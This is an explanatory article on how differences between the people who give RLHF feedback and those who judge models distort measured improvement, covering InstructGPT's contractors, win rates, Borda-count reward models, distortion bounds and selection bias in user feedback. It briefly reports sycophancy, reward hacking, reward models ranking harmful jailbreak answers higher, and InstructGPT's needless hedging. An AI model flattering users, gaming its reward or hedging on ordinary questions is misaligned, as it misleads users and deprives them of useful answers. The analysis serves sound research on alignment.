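# When the people who give feedback on an AI model differ from those who judge it: effects on measured improvement

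## Who gives the feedback, who judges the result, and whom is the model for?

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. That alone does not make it a useful assistant. Given "What is the capital of France?", a model at this stage may continue with more questions about capitals, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Developers therefore finetune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Much of this material records what people liked in the model's writing. The best-known method for training on such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022.

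The people who give feedback on a model may differ from the people who judge whether it improved, and both may differ from the people who use it. A developer may train on thumbs-ups from ordinary users and then ask doctors or programmers to score the result. Or paid contractors may pick the better answers during training, and the public may judge the model after release. If these groups want different things, the reported improvement depends partly on who judged it.

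### How human choices become a new model

InstructGPT, a finetuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, is a good case study because its makers described their procedure in unusual detail. It became the default model for OpenAI's paying developers in January 2022 and is now obsolete, but later training methods built on it. The account below is based on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

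1. The developer collects prompts (the questions and instructions people type) and outputs (what the model writes back). Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions on a web page called the Playground, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI might train on their text. Hired contractors wrote other prompts themselves. The contractors also wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these before anyone compared its outputs.

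2. People compare outputs. A contractor saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. Records of this sort are preference data. Customers had written about 80% of the 33,000 prompts used here, but contractors did all the ranking.

3. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an output. No new people enter at this point.

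4. The language model trains against the reward model. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them, all from customers), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its earlier self, so that it does not drift into text that the reward model overrates. People supplied the prompts for this stage but no labels.

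5. People judge the new model against the old one, on prompts kept out of training. For InstructGPT the main judges were the same contractors.

The reward model gives each output a single number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses one r for everybody, so it assumes that the people who supplied the choices share one underlying preference. In practice they differ in expertise, attention and values. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers this problem at length.

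Some current methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the preference data. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a program can check, and language models produce much of the feedback that humans once gave. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage and buy them from professional workforces through specialised vendors, where even small contracts can cost half a million dollars. Many products also collect choices from their own users, sometimes for training and sometimes only to compare models.

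### Roles and kinds of people

A feedback giver is anyone whose reactions or choices are used to train the model. Two kinds of people commonly fill this role. General users work with the model for their own purposes, and some of them leave a reaction. Selected raters are people a developer has chosen, screened or hired to judge outputs, such as medical specialists or trained contractors with no specialty. Either kind can also judge the final result. The target population is everyone the developer means to serve, including users who never leave feedback.

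A population gap exists when feedback givers and selected raters differ in a way that affects which output they prefer. A difference in age or nationality does not count if it has no effect on their preferences.

For InstructGPT, selected raters both gave the feedback and judged the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta instead trained on chatbot users' heart reactions, reasoning that expert annotators may not share everyday users' priorities. On Arena, a public website, general users judge models by voting between the answers of two anonymous models, whatever those models were trained on.

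| Who gives the feedback | Who judges the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selected raters | Selected raters | InstructGPT's main evaluation |
| General users | General users | Meta's model, judged by how often users react with a heart |
| General users | Selected raters | The same model, judged by a score learned from expert annotators |
| Selected raters | General users | A model trained on contractors' choices, then voted on at Arena |

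A gap can show up only in the last two rows. When the same group gives the feedback and judges the result, the gap stays hidden, because any taste peculiar to that group shapes the model and then raises its scores.

### Who InstructGPT's contractors were

OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates in four ways. The researchers labelled a set of texts for sensitive content (toxic, sexual, violent, political) and checked how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. They did the same with rankings of model outputs. Candidates then wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, and made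 the final choice by judgment.

Two of the four parts thus measured agreement with OpenAI's own researchers, so the pool leaned towards the researchers' view of a good answer before it ranked any training examples. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, an instruction in which customers had no say.

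The contractors' instructions also changed between training and testing. They prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. So even here, where one group did both jobs, the standards for training and evaluation differed slightly.

Any two contractors agreed on which output was better 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. That is respectable for such open-ended material, and close to the agreement of about 73% among the researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Still, in about a quarter of comparisons, a different contractor would have chosen the other output. Only one person labelled most comparisons, so it is seldom possible to tell which ones.

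The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### What the held-out labelers could show

People who have trained a model to please them may rate it highly for that reason, so OpenAI hired a separate set of labelers who had produced none of the training data. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), these held-out labelers came from the same two firms as the original contractors but took no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors, and agreed with one another somewhat more often, 77.3% of the time.

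As a further check, the researchers divided the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for contractors in the four groups and 69.6% for those in the fifth.

These two results are evidence that the gain was not specific to 40 individuals and did not depend on the judges having passed a test of agreement with the researchers. The reward-model result is the weaker of the two, since every contractor in it had passed the same screening.

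Neither check measured what customers prefer. The held-out labelers, like the original ones, were freelancers from the same firms judging requests that other people had written. If paid raters in general like cautious, thorough-looking answers more than customers do, both groups would favour the same model, and the test would come out just as well. The evaluation did use prompts from customers whose data played no part in training, and the result held up on prompts that customers had written for the old GPT-3. These prompts tested the model on new requests but not against new opinions, because nobody asked those customers which answer they preferred.

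GPT-3 was also easy to beat, because it often failed to attempt the task at all, and almost any group of readers would notice the difference. Agreement about such a large gain is probably a poor guide to what happens when a developer compares two good models that differ mainly in tone, length or caution. OpenAI made a similar point about its own result and called for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree. Four years later, Lambert still lists as an open question whether preferences collected in a professional setting transfer to the people who use the model.

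### Whom was the model for?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Customers also had influence, but only through the prompts they sent. They were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. They were also not always the final users. A company that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, while those people may not want to. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is "the right source of preferences".

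Whether a population gap is a fault depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose choice binds the developer even when the developer disagrees.

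Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension. On that reading, contractors can differ from customers as long as they match the researchers, and a high agreement rate is a good sign. If the same contractors are supposed to show what users want, the developer needs a pool that resembles the users or can reliably predict what they want, and screening for agreement with the researchers works against that purpose. High agreement is also no longer a sign of quality, because real users disagree with one another.

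The two readings can coincide, because designers may want whatever the users want. In that case, on Coyne's account, they should choose annotators for how well they track users' preferences, not for how closely they resemble the designers. Most companies that sell an assistant to the public would presumably describe their aim that way, which gives them a reason to check how well their raters match their users.

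### Terms for measuring improvement

A first-person rating comes from the person who wrote the prompt and needed the answer. ChatGPT collects such ratings when it shows a user two replies to the same question and asks which is better. An outside rating comes from someone who reads another person's conversation. All the judgments of InstructGPT on customers' prompts were outside ratings by contractors, who had to infer what the customer wanted without seeing where the answer would be used. They marked the intent as unclear for about 8% of the test prompts.

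First-person ratings have their own weakness. Lambert passes on a question inspired by John Schulman, one of InstructGPT's makers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also pick the better answer. The worry is that this encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because people who have just stated an opinion may reward the answer that shares it.

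A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the new model's output to the old one's. It does not measure how much better the new output is, and it means little unless readers know what the new model was compared with. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% against GPT-3 but fell to 71% when GPT-3 was better prompted.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares what they do. Han and colleagues, for example, split users among three versions of Meta's chatbot and counted heart reactions in each group. Users don't have to compare two answers or even know about the test. Because the assignment is random, a difference between large groups is unlikely to be due to who is in them.

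Measured improvement is the gain found with any of these procedures, and it depends on who judges, on which prompts, and by what method. Perceived improvement is the gain that users experience or report. This distinction raises the questions of how measured improvement is affected when the people who give feedback differ from those who judge, and how a developer could measure perceived improvement directly when many of the people concerned never rate anything.

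## How can a difference between the two groups distort measured improvement?

A win rate sounds like a fact about two models, but it is an average, and the developer chooses most of what goes into it. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, list the ingredients: a supply of prompts, the old model's outputs, the new model's outputs, and the probability that a judge prefers one output to the other. A developer can pick the prompts and the models directly. The probability of preference depends on the people who judge and the conditions they judge under. Measured improvement is therefore

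W(judges, prompts, procedure) = the average probability that a judge from this group, on one of these prompts and under this procedure, prefers the new output

and the new model has improved, by this measure, if W is above 50%.

Most developers presumably want W for the target population, on the prompts those people write, under conditions close to ordinary use. Instead, they measure W for the judges, prompts and procedure they could arrange. The difference between the two is an error that won't shrink with more judgments or disappear with a more sophisticated statistic. Taking the judges as given, Zhang and Ranganath prove that a win rate, or a version that first transforms the probabilities without changing their order, is the only score that respects both the choices people make and how often each prompt and output occurs.

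Judges and prompts are hard to separate in practice because people ask their own questions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) therefore describe training data as a distribution over person-query pairs, and distinguish it from the distribution of queries the model receives after release.

### Four sources of a gap

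The two groups may like different things. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated model responses, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. One group may also know more than the other. A pharmacist notices a wrong dose that most patients would miss.

Labelers' knowledge includes beliefs about the model, which can also affect their feedback. A labeler who judges unfinished work, such as the opening steps of a long task, must guess how the model would continue. Someone who imagines a flawless model may prefer a bold opening that the real model will fail to follow through. Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, prove an upper limit on the harm from such mistaken beliefs. The limit depends on how far the labelers' beliefs are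 from an ideal set. In a study with human participants, they also found that beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly affected people's preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. In their simulations, labelers often gave worse guidance when they assumed that the agent would act perfectly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes correcting for such errors by modelling what evaluators believe, for instance that a robot has grasped a ball when it hasn't, but acknowledges that nobody can specify those beliefs precisely.

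Two groups with identical tastes can report different win rates if they send different prompts. Suppose everyone prefers the new model 70% of the time on code and 45% of the time on letters. A group that sends 80% code and 20% letters will report a win rate of 65%, while a group that sends 20% code and 80% letters will report 50%.

The two groups may also follow different procedures, including how long people spend, what instructions they follow, and whether they see one answer or two. The 3,603 annotators behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their own opinion, whereas many annotation projects supply a rubric. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users who compare two answers during their own work are unpaid and have no duty to be consistent. Instructions can matter a great deal. Anthropic collected comparisons in two batches, asking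 raters to pick the more helpful response in one and the more harmless response in the other. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on each batch and tested both on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The batches also contained different kinds of prompts, so the instructions don't explain the whole difference.

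Finally, users choose whether to give feedback, and some outputs draw reactions more readily than others. A user who doesn't react may still like the output. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy the response. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and press it once the final answer arrives, so a reward model trained on thumbs comes to favour long answers over questions. This selection alone can reverse the result of a comparison. If 60% of users prefer the new model, but those who prefer the old one are twice as likely to give feedback (10% against 5%), the new model's win rate in the feedback is 43%.

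Distinguishing these sources matters because they need different fixes. If a gap closes once both groups judge the same prompts, the prompts caused it. If it closes once they follow the same instructions at the same pace, the procedure caused it. The gap reflects a difference in taste or knowledge only if it remains after both changes, among people who all had to answer.

### One update, two verdicts

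Let 80% of a model's users be general users, who prefer the new version in 60% of comparisons, and let 20% be experts, who prefer it in 35%. Weighted by headcount, the win rate is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 35% = 55%

An all-expert panel reports 35%. The developer would ship the update based on one number and send it back for more work based on the other, although both calculations are correct.

A larger panel of experts would make the 35% figure more precise but would not correct it. With 10,000 independent expert judgments, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A panel that mixes the two groups would do better. Each extra percentage point of experts lowers the reported win rate by a quarter of a point, so the panel correctly shows an improvement as long as experts make up less than 40% of it.

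The 55% win rate depends on counting each user once. If each expert sends three times as many prompts as each other user, experts account for 43% of the traffic and the win rate per prompt is 49%, so the same update narrowly loses by that measure.

The example assumes that each group's win rate stays the same regardless of who wrote the prompt, and it gives slight and strong preferences equal weight. The arithmetic also does not show whether the experts saw an error that the others missed.

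### Training towards one group's taste

In that example the new model already existed, but a difference between the two groups also affects what the new model becomes, because training selects for what the feedback givers like. Suppose that drafts of an answer vary independently in substance and style, each measured in standard deviations. Feedback givers score a draft as 0.6 × substance + 0.8 × style. One possible panel of raters cares mainly about substance and mildly dislikes the style, so it scores a draft as 0.96 × substance − 0.28 × style. A harsher panel uses 0.6 × substance − 0.8 × style, giving substance the same weight as the feedback givers do but disliking the style as much as they like it.

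With weights like these, the correlation between two groups' scores is the sum of the products of their weights. For the mild panel it is 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.35. For the harsh panel it is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

Suppose the model writes four drafts, and training teaches it to produce the one that the feedback givers score highest. If their scores are normally distributed, the best of four drafts scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the two groups' scores are jointly normal with correlation r, a draft that the feedback givers score g standard deviations above the mean is, on average, r × g standard deviations above the mean for the raters. The raters' scores therefore improve by an average of r × 1.03 standard deviations.

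| | Feedback givers | Mild panel (r = 0.35) | Harsh panel (r = −0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.36 | −0.29 |
| Win rate against one unselected draft | 80% | 60% | 42% |

Substance improved by 0.62 standard deviations regardless of who is judging, but the harsh panel still reports a loss because the style it dislikes increased by 0.82. Stronger selection makes this worse. Choosing the best of 16 drafts raises the feedback givers' score by 1.77 and lowers the harsh panel's by 0.49.

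Developers train this way. Han and colleagues used best-of-four selection for Meta's chatbot and found that the predicted chance of a heart reaction correlated positively with the helpfulness score and negatively with the safety score. Something similar happens when one reward model picks the outputs and another, trained on different people's preferences, judges them. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) attributes a smaller gain under one such judge to the fact that it disagrees more with the model that picked the outputs.

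The calculation assumes that the four drafts are independent, that the score captures the feedback givers' taste exactly, and that the correlation is the same among the highest-scoring drafts as among ordinary ones. A real reward model captures people's taste imperfectly, so even the feedback givers would gain less than 1.03. The correlation is probably also weaker among the highest-scoring drafts, because some of them score well only because of quirks in the score (reward hacking).

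### When the same people train and judge

In the example above, the feedback givers gain 1.03 with either panel. If they also judge the result, the developer measures a gain of 1.03 whether the other group gains 0.36 or loses 0.29.

In a related failure, a reward model can score well on the preference dataset it was trained on but transfer poorly to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), one training method did very well on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset it had trained on, but its score for transfer to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons was negative. Such datasets differ in prompts and instructions as well as in people, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a difference in taste.

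A developer can isolate the effect of differences between the groups by training one model on group A's feedback and another on group B's, then having both groups judge each model against the same earlier model. The win rates below are invented.

| | Judged by general users | Judged by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on general users' feedback | 62% | 48% |
| Trained on experts' feedback | 57% | 55% |

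A developer with only the top row would see a gap of 14 points and might blame it all on training for the wrong people. But experts are harder to please in general: averaged over the two models, they give win rates 8 points lower. To remove that effect, compare the models within each group of judges. General users favour the model trained on their own feedback by 62 − 57 = 5 points, and experts favour theirs by 55 − 48 = 7. The average, 6 points, is the own-group advantage. Written W(trained on, judged by), it is

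½ × [W(A, A) − W(B, A) + W(B, B) − W(A, B)]

Statisticians call the quantity in brackets an interaction. A group's general strictness cancels out of it, and so does any overall difference in quality between the groups' data, which might arise if experts label more carefully. If the advantage is near zero, the groups may still give different win rates, but it matters little whose feedback the developer trains on.

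For the test to be reliable, both groups have to label the same pairs of outputs, in equal numbers and under the same instructions. The judges should be new members of each group, since otherwise the test partly measures how much people favor their own earlier choices. Finetuning also varies from run to run, so each cell needs several trained models. With only one, chance variation could be mistaken for a difference between the groups.

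One suitable dataset is MultiPref, which is public and described in *ResponseRank* (2025). It contains 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and by two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Researchers could train one model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on the experts', using the same prompts and outputs. However, the dataset's official labels merge all four opinions by majority vote, which hides the difference between the groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, models behaved differently depending on which group's preferences they learned from. An own-group advantage requires such a difference, but the difference doesn't prove that each group prefers the model trained on its own preferences.

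### What one reward model makes of a mixed group

If a developer pools feedback from both groups, a standard reward model still has to resolve their disagreements, because it gives each output only one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another output picked at random.

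*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the trained scores put the outputs in the same order as their Borda counts. Training adjusts the scores until each output's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, and a higher average win rate requires a higher score.

Suppose answer A is short and friendly, B is thorough, and C is thorough but clumsy. General users, who make up 60% of the population, rank them A, B, C from best to worst. Experts, the other 40%, rank them B, C, A.

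| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of people prefer A to B, the reward model scores B about 0.3 points higher, which amounts to predicting that 58% would choose B. Training then pushes the model from A towards B. If the developer asks the same population that gave the feedback to compare the two outputs, the new one loses 40 to 60, even though nobody misreported their preferences. An expert panel would give the update a win rate of 100%.

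Without C, A would win instead of B. What the model learns can therefore depend on which drafts are in the pool, and Halpern and colleagues note that even reworded copies of one answer can shift the scores of the others. They also describe a common practice of taking a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win and would choose A in this case.

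Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are high-income and each lose 0.05 units of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 0.9. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 0.14. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and a reward model fitted to them scores the omission about 1.4 points higher.

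Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks outputs by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, except for some unusual distributions. This condition might hold when the deviations come from random inattention, but it fails when most people find an output slightly annoying and a few badly need it. They also prove that in such a setting no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

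The Borda result assumes unlimited data, comparison pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and they can rank two outputs wrongly even when every annotator agrees which is better. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem proving that this can happen with reward models that add up fixed features of an output, but the theorem doesn't show how common it is.

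On real data, mixing standards has produced a compromise that neither side chose. When Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled Anthropic's two batches, the resulting reward model scored the harmful answer to a jailbreak higher 25.1% of the time. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each output, with a wide range indicating disagreement. Judging outputs by the low end of that range cut the figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary single score reveals little of this disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models score divisive pairs about as confidently as pairs on which annotators agree.

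### How much benefit can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the loss. Each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each output, and chooses between outputs with the same formula that reward models use, applied to that user's own benefits. A parameter β sets how reliably people pick what is better for them. At β = 5, someone who gets 1 from one output and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The distortion of a training method is

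(highest average benefit that any model could give) / (average benefit that the trained model gives)

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 at β = 5. Unlimited users don't help. The proof rests on a population like the following, with numbers chosen here for β = 5. Four fifths of users get 0.1 from an ordinary answer and nothing from a specialised one. The other fifth get 1 from the specialised answer and nothing from the ordinary one. The majority picks the specialised answer 38% of the time, because it barely cares, and the minority picks it 99% of the time. The win rate is 0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 99%, or almost exactly 50%. Yet the specialised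 answer gives an average benefit of 0.20 and the ordinary one 0.08. An evaluation by win rate would call the models equal when one is worth two and a half times as much.

Standard RLHF produces more distortion than the unavoidable minimum. Without the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most with β². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in β if the outputs people compared were very different from those the model tends to write. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a model whose outputs would not lose on average to those of any other permitted model, so it never has to reduce a divided population's preferences to one score per output.

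These results also apply to leaderboards. Arena fits the same formula to its visitors' votes, so Gölz and colleagues conclude that its top model could, in the worst case, be far less useful to the average visitor than some lower-ranked one. The formula may also describe people's choices poorly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that it fails on Arena for models that resemble each other. A check on MultiPref compared a small and a large version of one model, using a multiplier that should equal 1 if the formula holds. The multiplier was 1.81 for crowdworkers and 1.14 for experts. Because this check covered a single pair of models, it is only weak evidence that the two groups depart from the formula differently.

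Ordinary cases may also be much milder than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the theory to products that have some information about each user and can give different people different outputs. Its method gives every listed group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning. Even Nash learning's distortion was therefore far below the theoretical limit, though choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing an answer. The new method requires data on which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use.

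Collecting more information from each person would also help. With only one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between two strong opinions. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them, under certain conditions on how preferences vary. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

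All the distortion guarantees assume that the feedback givers are a random sample of the people the model serves, and the losses described here arise even when they are. If they are not, the guarantees apply to the population the feedback givers represent, and the people the model serves may fare better or worse.

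## Which users give feedback, and whom do they speak for?

In a real product, the people who give feedback are seldom a random sample of the target population, because they must first use the product, notice that it accepts feedback, bother to give some, and mean it. Survey researchers separate these steps. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, distinguishes the target population from the people a survey could reach, and both from the people who answer. A margin of error covers only random sampling variation among people who had a real chance to reply. It doesn't account for people the survey couldn't reach or those who didn't answer.

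### Who uses the product

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022. The model was weak by current standards, but few companies have published as much about who gave them feedback. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), only adults in the United States who accepted the terms could use it, and they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. The feedback therefore came from US adults who were curious about an experimental chatbot and willing to share what they typed. People who left after one bad answer had little chance to give feedback.

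A developer can instead recruit people by quota. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. They matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas in 33 other countries so that no region dominated. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a newer project, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in Britain and the US judged 28 models. The organisers recruited them from 22 groups defined by place, age, ethnicity and politics.

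A quota controls only the characteristics it covers. Everyone in both projects was a paid worker on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and PRISM's sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Only a minority of its participants used language models every week. A sample that matches a country's census may suit a question about the public but be wrong for a product whose users are mostly young programmers.

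### Who presses the button

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed BlenderBot's first three months. About 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, 19% of conversations contained one, and fewer than one in 20 of the bot's messages received one. A "feedback rate" is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it is a share of users, conversations or messages. The heart reactions that Han and colleagues used for training were far rarer, at about 0.1%.

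Written feedback is scarce too. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any, and much of that was as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users of chat assistants and grouped the obstacles to giving feedback into common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for measured improvement, because a user who can't check an answer can't report the error in it. The researchers then built an interface with six aids to giving feedback, and 20 people tried both it and ordinary ChatGPT. Participants gave more and better feedback with the new interface. A redesigned interface can therefore change who gives feedback even when the users and the model stay the same.

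The more serious problem is that people's opinion of an answer affects whether they press the button. Xu and colleagues could study this because they hired crowdworkers to rate samples of the bot's messages, including messages that had received no reaction.

| What the user did | Share of these messages that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Pressed thumbs up | 90% |
| Nothing | 83% |
| Pressed thumbs down: other reason | 71% |
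| Pressed thumbs down: nonsensical | 53% |
| Pressed thumbs down: inappropriate | 46% |
| Pressed thumbs down: off topic | 38% |

About half of users' thumbs ratings were positive, although crowdworkers rated 83% of the bot's messages good. Part of the difference comes from selection. Combining the crowdworkers' ratings with message counts shows that users reacted to about 7% of the messages crowdworkers considered bad, but only about 3% of those they considered good. The rest comes from disagreement between the two groups, since crowdworkers gave a "good" rating to nearly half of the messages that users gave a thumbs-down. A simple count of thumbs mixes these two effects.

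The gap may be as large in current products. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) mentions a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true satisfaction of 83%. The 83% is a statistical reconstruction, so it is weaker evidence than BlenderBot's ratings.

Course evaluations have a similar weakness, since students' willingness to comment varies with how satisfied they are. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that analysed such evaluations by computer and found that only 22 discussed the bias from missing responses.

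### Reweighting, and where it fails

If some groups respond more than others, a developer can give their answers less weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses the standard formula:

weight = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the feedback givers)

It then copies the labels of under-represented annotators until the proportions come out right.

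The earlier update has a true win rate of 55%, with 60% of general users and 35% of experts preferring it. In this example, the product has 8,000 general users and 2,000 experts, and the experts are much more likely to leave feedback.

| | General users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share who leave feedback | 1% | 8% |
| Feedback for the new model | 48 | 56 |
| Feedback for the old model | 32 | 104 |
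| Weight | 0.80 / 0.33 = 2.4 | 0.20 / 0.67 = 0.3 |

The raw win rate is 104 out of 240, or 43%. The weighted win rate is (2.4 × 48 + 0.3 × 56) / 240 = 55%, which is correct. Weighting increases the margin of error from about 6 points to about 9, because 80 people now account for four fifths of the result.

Now suppose that in both groups, people who prefer the old model are twice as likely to respond. General users send 48 votes for the new model and 64 against, and experts send 56 for and 208 against. The new model's raw win rate falls to 28%. Reweighting raises it to 39%, which is still 16 points too low and wrongly suggests that most users prefer the old model. Reweighting corrects each group's share of the total but not the skew in the votes within each group.

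Collecting more feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because two different situations produce identical data:

| 8,000 general users | Prefer the new model | Response rate if they prefer new / old | Votes for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy users respond more | 60% | 1% / 2% | 48 / 64 |
| Everyone responds equally | 43% | 1.4% / 1.4% | 48 / 64 |

Morandi and Viswanathan showed the same failure in a simulation. They took answers with quality scores from a public dataset, sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and simulated users who reacted to some of the answers. The true share of good answers was 62.5%. When the chance of a reaction depended only on the topic, a standard reweighting method's estimate was off by 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react, the estimate was 26% from the raw feedback and only 38% after reweighting.

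Their own method did better, with an estimate of 55% and a plausible range of 38% to 72%. It assumes in advance roughly how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Versions with weaker assumptions missed by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan seem too optimistic in saying that an operator can get the necessary facts from any feedback channel. The operator sees how many thumbs-downs arrive for each thumbs-up. In the table above, that ratio is 1.33 in both rows, although unhappy users are twice as likely as happy ones to respond in one row and equally likely in the other. To work out the relative response rates from that ratio, the operator would have to know how many users are unhappy, which is what the method is trying to estimate.

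Estimating the true win rate requires information about the users who did not vote. Without any assumption about them, 48 votes for and 64 against from 8,000 users are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 0.6% to 99.2%. A developer could instead pick 400 users at random and ask them directly, with reminders or a small payment. If 360 answer and 60% of those prefer the new model, the figure for all 400 must lie between 54% and 64%, whatever the other 40 think. Sampling error adds about 5 points either way. If only 200 answer, with the same 60% preference, the range widens to between 30% and 80%, so it is better to pursue replies from the users already chosen than to invite more. In a related approach, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers rate messages without reactions. This is cheaper, but it measures the crowdworkers' opinions instead of the silent users'.

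### Careless and hostile answers

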